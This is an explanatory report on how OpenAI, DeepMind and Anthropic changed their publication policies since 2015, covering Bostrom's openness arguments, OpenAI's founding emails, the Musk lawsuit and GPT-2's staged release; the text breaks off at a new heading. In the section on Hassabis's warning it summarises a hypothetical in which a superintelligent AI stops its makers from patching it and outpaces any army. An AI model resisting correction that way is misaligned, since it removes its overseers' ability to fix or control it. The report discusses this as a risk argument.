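# The changing publication policies of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic since 2015

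## What an AI laboratory can publish, and why it might hold back

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, each decide how much of their work to make public, and their policies have changed considerably since 2015. The starting point was traditional publishing, in which researchers release their results as papers, often with code and data, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The three laboratories now keep much more of their work private. They often cite safety, while critics often attribute the secrecy to competition.

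Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. After a reorganisation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept control of the company and held 26% of its shares. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

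Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the Gemini language models.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. Under its terms, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

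### The separate things a laboratory can release

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can be more open about some parts of its work than others. The main parts are listed below.

| What a laboratory can release | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|
| The idea | Knowledge that an approach works, which spares a skilled team many failed attempts |
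| The training method | The model's design, size and training settings; with enough detail, others can build something similar |
| Code | A working version of the method, which saves time and lowers the skill needed |
| Training data | Material for training another model, and a chance to look for bias or private information |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run and alter the model |
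| API access | Use of the model through the developer's servers, without the weights; the developer can monitor this use and end it |
| Risk evaluations | Results of tests for dangerous abilities and failures, usually in a "system card" or "model card" that the developer issues with the model |

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, placed the ways of giving access to a model on a scale that runs from fully closed through staged release, use through a website, API access and downloadable weights to the release of every component. Outsiders can sometimes get more than a developer has chosen to release. They worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by querying them through the API. Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model on its own servers for a while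 before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

An AI laboratory can publish its risk evaluations of a model and withhold nearly everything else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it published a 244-page system card for the model but declined to release the model to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release. Anthropic gave access to a selected group of technology partners so that defenders could prepare before other developers built models with the same abilities.

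Meta has done roughly the reverse with its Llama models. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta releases neither the training code nor the data. The Llama models are therefore open-weight, and most specialists would not call them open source.

Outsiders may be unable to check even a long document. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results reported for these two later Anthropic models. Some of those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools.

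### Safety reasons for withholding

The most familiar reason to hold back is the risk of misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether a published finding does more to help people who want to cause harm or people trying to stop them. How much attackers gain depends on whether they can use the finding and whether they would have obtained it anyway. A well-funded intelligence agency may already have it, and a petty fraudster may not be able to follow the paper. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply a result but not discover it. What the laboratory releases also matters, because a theoretical insight helps mainly people with the skill to build on it, while people with much less skill may be able to use finished code or weights.

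How much defenders gain from publication depends on whether a defence exists and how hard it is to put in place. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had relied too much on ideas from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the manufacturer can write a fix and send it to every user. A program that imitates a relative's voice on the telephone exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, and no manufacturer can send out a fix for that. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the balance between attackers and defenders differs from field to field and that nobody can assume AI research favours defenders, though they did not claim that it generally favours attackers.

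Bostrom's main concern was racing. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. In his example, making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place, possibly to someone who skips the work. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

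Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. Bostrom gave no figures for this, but as an illustration, if each developer had an independent one-in-ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one did would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

This argument is about the final period before very advanced AI. Bostrom saw that it might not apply to papers published long before then, since their contents would have spread anyway, so a laboratory could start open and close later. But he also saw that a promise of openness the laboratory can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such sharing was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

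### Safety reasons for publishing

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. Bostrom suggested that this matters more for safety than for performance, because developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Publication also warns defenders of what attackers may soon be able to do, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe weigh against the help it gives attackers.

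The case for publishing is simplest for safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended or to find out whether they do. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least where it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes a better product. It therefore also counts as capabilities research, which makes AI systems cheaper or better at tasks in general.

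Another concern is the concentration of power. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that many people in the debate justifiably feared letting a small group create human-level AI and determine its values. Solaiman argued that when only large companies control existing systems, those companies also steer the direction of research.

Bostrom offered a model of why secrecy favours large groups. In it, an AI system needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. For a group of *n* researchers who share their work, the probability of finding a particular idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find every idea, and this ratio grows quickly with *k*. With *ry*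 = 0.1 and a group of ten, it is about 6.6 for one idea and about 290 for three. When everyone publishes, most of the ideas are already public and only the last one remains to be found, so small groups have a much better chance.

That may or may not be reassuring, since it could mean that no single company dominates or that a small, unaccountable group gets there first. And if computing power matters more than ideas, openness about ideas mostly helps whoever can buy the most computers. Overall, Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals looked good, while openness about science and code could be harmful near the end of a race. He called his conclusions tentative, and they rest on reasoning about a future race rather than data from a real one.

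### Commercial reasons on both sides

A company has a commercial reason to keep a method secret, because it can charge for the results until somebody else works the method out. If it publishes, rivals can copy the method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

The business case for publishing is less obvious but has often been strong, largely because publishing helps companies recruit. Researchers build their reputations on papers and conference talks, so they prefer employers who allow both. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their company's research with outside work. A company can also profit from giving something away if it sells a related product, as when a software firm releases a program free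 and charges for support.

Partial openness can bring some of both benefits. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) describes companies that release weights to encourage wide use while protecting their training methods and data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) discusses a form of this called "open-washing", in which a developer claims openness for its reputational or legal benefits without releasing what would make the model fully open.

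### Telling one motive from the other

A laboratory that withholds a training method may be trying to prevent misuse, slow a race or protect its income, and an observer sees the same thing in each case. Suppose the observer initially considers safety and profit equally likely motives. If a laboratory motivated by safety would withhold the method 90% of the time, and one motivated by profit would do so 80% of the time, then learning that the laboratory withheld it raises the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to about 53%.

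Danger and commercial value tend to grow together, which makes a laboratory's reasons for withholding a model harder to identify. Solaiman found that between 2018 and 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (another name for weights) were mostly towards the open end of the scale, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Either greater risk or greater commercial value would explain this pattern. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives both explanations. Some developers warned that users could strip the safeguards from open-weight models, while other observers pointed out that secrecy began when the models became economically useful.

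A company can honestly believe a convenient argument, so its sincerity is limited evidence that the argument is right. Bostrom remarked in a note that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are. Outsiders have their own leanings. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies. She has spoken of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic used in its marketing, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known defenders of open models, was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, whose strategy was to give weights away.

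Five kinds of evidence can still make one explanation more likely than another. The first is what people at the laboratory said at the time, both privately and publicly. An email written before a decision is stronger evidence than an explanation given after criticism began, and a difference between the private and public reasons is the strongest evidence of this kind. However, private messages are not always candid, because people also write them to persuade colleagues or investors.

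Another way to test a laboratory's stated reason for withholding something is to check whether the withheld part is the dangerous part. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that can break into computers, but a poor reason to withhold a general description of where the training data came from. This test works well for claims about misuse but badly for claims about racing, because a laboratory that fears a race and one that fears for its sales will both want to hide whatever helps their rivals catch up.

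The timing of a restriction can help show why a laboratory adopted it. Safety is a more likely motive when the restriction follows a worrying test result, and commercial interest is more likely when it follows a competitor's launch or the laboratory's first large revenues.

A laboratory can also give outside safety researchers access that it denies to rivals. Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside groups did research based on its users' conversations. They never saw the raw conversations, but they were free to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only to check its accuracy and to look for private user data, material that would help people break its usage rules, and its own confidential information. The last ground could be used to protect commercial secrets, but the pilot is still hard to explain if the only aim is to keep outsiders away.

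The last consideration is what the laboratory gave up by its choice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has applied the theory of costly signals to AI: a promise is more believable if the sender would lose something by breaking it. The loss may be embarrassment after a public commitment, money spent at the outset, or continuing payments. Some losses can also be recovered. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview when it held the model back, but a reputation for caution, and for having a model too powerful to sell, may have made up for part of the loss. A laboratory usually loses even less by withholding a training method, because it gives up some recruits and some credit among scientists but keeps its lead.

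## OpenAI's founding promise and its private reservations, 2015 to 2017

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit that would do research without needing to earn a return. OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish, and it did not cover training data or the weights of finished models.

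OpenAI's co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman went further than the announcement in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted the exchange a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex (Alexander, 2015). Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day and said that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. In reply, Altman treated openness as a safety measure. He said that most people are good, and that many AIs could contain a bad actor better than a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

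OpenAI also made commitments in legal documents. In its certificate of incorporation, filed three days before the launch, it pledged to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", without defining when that would be. OpenAI attached the certificate to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general. On the form, it wrote that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly "along the way".

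OpenAI made its firmest commitment in its application for tax-exempt status, dated September 1, 2016, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted that November. The Associated Press later obtained a copy, and ABC News published the main passages in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the general public was "central to the mission". It said it would publish results on its website and release software under open source licences, and that it had no plans to help develop commercial products. It intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, which is compatible with letting everybody use it.

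The application also described the research as "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". US tax regulations use nearly the same phrase for one way a scientific organisation can show that its research serves the public. OpenAI's lawyers may have chosen the words for that reason, but the organisation still gained a tax exemption partly because of them. The passages ABC News quoted contain no exception for dangerous research.

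One version of the launch announcement contained a hint of an exception. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reposted the text the same day. In that copy, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible", as does the passage Alexander quoted on December 17. Either somebody removed "safely" within a week or OpenAI sent out two versions. The sentence is about distributing AI in general, so the word is not enough to establish a publication policy, but the founders' emails contain much plainer reservations.

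### Private plans for holding work back

Most of these emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. Some are court exhibits and others come from blog posts in which OpenAI defended itself, so people trying to win the case chose much of what outsiders can read.

Altman wrote to Musk on May 25, 2015, that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. On June 24 he sent a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a group of five people would decide the unclear cases. They would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

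Altman returned to the subject in October, when he proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On November 20 he set out a more formal plan, in which the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied about other matters, saying he wanted more independence from Y Combinator and a different way of paying staff.

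The bylaws that the board adopted on January 4, 2016 did not include the rule Altman had proposed. They gave the directors authority over everything OpenAI did, so the directors could have stopped a release if they had heard about it in time, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them first. Altman had raised limits on openness with Musk at least three times before he told Levy that all the work would be available to everyone.

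### Openness and recruitment

The founders also wanted openness to attract staff. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the announcement and explained that it mainly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to make it a leading institution. On December 8, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent".

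They needed to offer recruits something besides money. In their drafts of the opening paragraphs, both men acknowledged that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone massive counteroffers, and he suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even after a raise, the founding team members earned $275,000 each plus a small stake in Y Combinator's companies, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Altman reported that the recruits were in good spirits, and that some were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

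The founders may well have believed what they wrote, and sincerity would have helped them recruit. In a private email that November, Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind" because its digital intelligence would be freely available to all, unlike DeepMind's. But openness also gave OpenAI a commercial advantage from the start, one that would shrink once the organisation was famous or could pay more.

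### Hassabis's warning

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk about open-source AI, which he had noticed Musk, Altman and others praising in interviews. He wrote that it would not "magically solve the safety problem" and that there were good arguments for thinking the approach was very dangerous. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious ones and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Earlier releases of the email blacked out the sender's name, but the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows Hassabis as the sender.

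Hassabis had a stake in the answer. OpenAI's founders had set it up largely to counter Google and DeepMind, and three weeks earlier OpenAI and DeepMind had been competing for the same people. DeepMind was also publishing a good deal of its research. But the argument he pointed to came from a writer who had no laboratory's interests to defend.

Alexander was less worried about Levy's Dr. Evil than about a race between Dr. Good, who would test a system until he was confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first. He would count it as a victory if anybody at all could control the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Because testing takes time, Dr. Good would need a head start to win, which he might get if the best researchers understood the danger and joined his team. But if he published his design for a superintelligence while he was still testing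 it, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch it on, so the most careless person with access would determine when it was first run.

Altman had told Levy that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Alexander gave two reasons why they might not. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within a month or so, leaving little time in which many people owned comparable systems. He cited evolution as a precedent. By his rough figures, it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons.

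His second reason was the difficulty of controlling AI. Programs rarely work as intended the first time. If Google Maps directs someone over a cliff, Google can patch it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might stop them from patching it. If takeoff is also fast, researchers may learn little from testing a weak system about the strong one that soon follows, so Dr. Good needs as much time for testing as possible.

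Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would do some good by preventing any company from gaining great power as the sole owner of AI. But he thought this benefit too small to justify the risk. He argued that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but its rivals outcompeted it, and that governments can break up monopolies. A company could resist a government only if its AI grew strong enough to defeat an army before anyone noticed, which would again be a hard takeoff. If such an AI stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real worry after all, and publishing the research would help him too.

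The argument is strongest for a nearly finished design, which OpenAI did not have in 2016. The evolutionary precedent applies only loosely, since engineers do not work by natural selection. The argument also depends on the careful developer being in the lead, and Musk did not believe that was the case. He wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone who distrusts the leader may think it safer to give everybody else the same knowledge.

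Alexander half expected this. After speaking to people in the field, he thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation" in an intensifying race. He hoped its leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and Altman had proposed one to Musk four weeks earlier.

The essay influenced later criticism. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites it in arguing that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors to DeepMind, some of them perhaps less committed to safety. It also cites Bostrom, whose paper on openness first appeared as a technical report in 2016. Both critics believed OpenAI's promise to share, as most outsiders did.

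### Sutskever's reply

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever, within minutes. Sutskever replied less than an hour later and did not dispute any of the essay's argument. He began by restating it: if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one.

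Sutskever himself emphasized hardware. Few people had overwhelming amounts of it in 2016, and most of them worked for large technology companies. So the people from whom OpenAI might one day withhold its work for safety reasons included its main competitors.

Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". This differed from the promise Altman had made to Levy. A company could satisfy Sutskever's version by selling a useful product and keeping its design secret, provided enough people benefited.

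Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". He had a safety reason for sharing less later, but the only reason he gave for being open at the time was competitive. Because he was writing to colleagues and had no critic to placate, the remark is good evidence that recruitment mattered. But it was an aside in a short email about a different question, so it does little to show that recruitment was the only reason.

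Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. He could have been agreeing with all of it or only with the last part. Altman and Brockman were copied in, but the published thread contains no reply from either.

### The reservation becomes public

The founders soon prepared to tell the public some of this. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer he sent to Musk, Brockman wrote that giving research away seemed the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. Musk thought the answer sounded good.

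Brockman's answer closely follows Sutskever's email, including the shift from sharing research to sharing its benefits, and gives the same reason OpenAI might become less open. But Brockman said OpenAI was open for the benefit of the world, and left out recruitment, which Sutskever had given as a reason.

OpenAI stated the policy more exactly on an early mission page. The page is undated but probably from the second half of 2017, because it gives a staff of 60 and an internal email from July 2017 gives 55. OpenAI wrote that it published at leading conferences and released software tools, and that it would "not keep information private for private benefit". In the long term, it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns", a subject its 2018 charter also addressed.

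This is the clearest standard OpenAI set itself in these years, because it separates an acceptable reason for secrecy from an unacceptable one. But it is hard to apply, because withholding a method from a reckless rival would serve both safety and OpenAI's own interests.

By then the leadership's view of the competition had changed. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that AI lacked powerful ideas, which come from top people, and that large computing clusters mattered less. In a June 2017 update, later published by OpenAI (2024), he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and put the smallest competitive cluster at 10 to 100 times its former size. A month later he wrote that OpenAI had reason to believe less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual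 work a person can. OpenAI had 600 of the specialised chips used for training and wanted 5,000.

Google had far more chips, so it stood to gain the most from any published idea. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that an organisation that could not seriously compete but kept doing research in the open might be helping Google "for free". He said Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk had raised a similar worry about China the previous July, writing that it would do whatever it took to get "what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018.

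These messages were about money and corporate structure, and nobody in them proposed to stop publishing. But they contain a competitive argument against openness that was absent in 2015, and it appeared before OpenAI had a product to sell.

### Principle or provisional policy

People who believe that OpenAI betrayed a principle can cite explicit public statements. Altman told an interviewer that all the work would be available to everyone. OpenAI told the tax authority that sharing research was central to its mission, eight months after Sutskever had written in a private email that it was "totally OK" not to share the science. Donors, recruits and officials could not see the private emails and could fairly rely on what they had been told.

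Others think that openness was provisional from the beginning, and the record of the founders' intentions supports them. Altman's June 2015 plan, written before the organisation had a name, already assumed that OpenAI would withhold some work. Sutskever and Brockman repeated the idea in 2016, and it was public from the time OpenAI published its mission page. OpenAI therefore did not invent the safety exception later to excuse a change of policy.

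On the provisional reading, a later decision to withhold something dangerous would be consistent with what OpenAI said in these years, but a decision to withhold something for profit would not. The founders discussed an exception for dangerous technology, and they expected to need it as they got closer to very powerful AI. They did not discuss an exception for methods that were merely valuable, and the mission page ruled one out. They also never settled how close to very powerful AI they had to be before the exception applied, or who would decide, which left the judgement to the people who stood to gain from secrecy.

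### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. In his complaint, he accused OpenAI of betrayal, saying it had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024).

OpenAI answered within days by publishing the exchange of January 2, 2016. OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and cited his reply, "Yup", as proof. The quotation from Sutskever in the body of the post stops just before the remark about recruitment. The exchange undercuts Musk's complaint that secrecy surprised him, but it has less bearing on what OpenAI owed the public, since one donor's private agreement could not release it from what it told everyone else.

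The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, by which time publishing had become a side issue. The main claims were that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves when they turned a charity into a business. Microsoft faced a claim of aiding the breach. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's side argued in closing that OpenAI's founding charter had required it to open-source its technology and put safety first. If "charter" meant the certificate of incorporation, OpenAI was obliged only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".

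OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. They argued that Musk had known this and sued because he could not control the company, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They also said the $38 million he gave had come without conditions.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years, which implies that Musk knew or should have known of his grounds for complaint by 2021. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise about publishing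 or anything else.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge had already said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it hears the case, it will probably consider only the question of when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed, according to a commentary from the University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

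## The 2018 charter and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of how it meant to pursue its mission. In the last passage, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at that time included "publishing most of our AI research". It also predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

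The word "most" already allowed for exceptions, and the rest is only a prediction. OpenAI did not say how dangerous a result would have to be before it was withheld, or who would decide. "Security" could mean preventing misuse, protecting models from theft or protecting a country. Still, OpenAI had now said publicly, in its main statement of principles, roughly what its founders had told each other by email two years earlier.

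OpenAI discussed competition in a separate clause of the charter and did not list it among the reasons for publishing less. It worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would probably have to share what it knew with a rival to keep that promise.

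However, OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affected society. Anyone who accepts this can defend keeping a method from competitors as a safety measure, since the lead is supposed to serve safety. This argument is not in the charter, but nothing there rules it out. OpenAI's earlier promise not to keep information private for private benefit had come closer to doing so, but the charter did not include it.

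### The mission in the tax returns

OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax returns. American charities must state their mission in a return each year, and the IRS can use the statement to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024. For 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". For 2018, it removed only that sentence and kept the claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

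A charity files its return after the year has ended, so OpenAI probably settled the new wording in 2019. The old sentence expressed a wish rather than a binding commitment, and OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less. But it gave safety and security as the reason there, and gave no reason in the return. OpenAI also removed the mention of sharing its "plans" along with its capabilities, and it is harder to see why sharing plans would be dangerous.

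In its return for 2021, OpenAI moved further from its original mission. It dropped the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" and instead aimed to develop and deploy the technology itself. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traced the same filings up to the return for 2024, in which OpenAI cut the mission to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

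### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenAI first acted publicly on the charter's prediction ten months after making it. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the previous version. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also described the model's mistakes. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time.

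OpenAI withheld the weights of the full model, the training code and the training data. It released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It also explained that it had chosen web pages for the training data by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had approved. A skilled team therefore had most of the information needed to reproduce the full model, but would have to pay for the training and work out the remaining details.

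OpenAI's stated reason was that people could misuse such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It quoted the charter's clause on publishing and described the decision as a possible early example of what the clause had predicted. It also called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

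OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months but did not promise to release anything more.

Three of the seven people who signed the post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. They had helped to defend withholding a model on safety grounds before starting their own company.

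### Four releases over nine months

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it published the second model. The term meant releasing a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, so that people could study the effects after each step. OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the whole nine months as a staged release OpenAI had chosen from the beginning. The February post contains no such plan, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treats the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's position.

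| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Figure OpenAI first gave | Other material released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples of text from all four models, part of the training data, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
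| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

In May, OpenAI said it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, and how soon other groups were likely to build and publish something similar. It had also looked at evidence of actual use, demonstrations of possible misuse, demand for the model for good purposes, and expert opinion. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train something comparable.

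By August, OpenAI had seen people use GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and help with creative writing. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI announced the third model and said it planned to release the last one within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third model changed its mind. OpenAI released the full model on November 5. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it acknowledged that others had published larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI's timeline of releases does not include the full training data.

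### The partner agreements

OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied its use for propaganda. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the text after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of texts.

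Some partners received the model itself, and others could use it only through a secure interface. The standard agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarised, allowed research only for approved purposes and banned commercial use and sharing with third parties. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and could publish only with its written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, so it could not block a paper merely because its findings were embarrassing or useful to competitors. The terms otherwise favoured OpenAI, whose liability was tightly limited while the partner's was unlimited.

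Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues thought the method would be hard to extend to many partners. More partners would also mean more chances of a leak or theft. They suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models under the same terms.

### Whether readers believed the text

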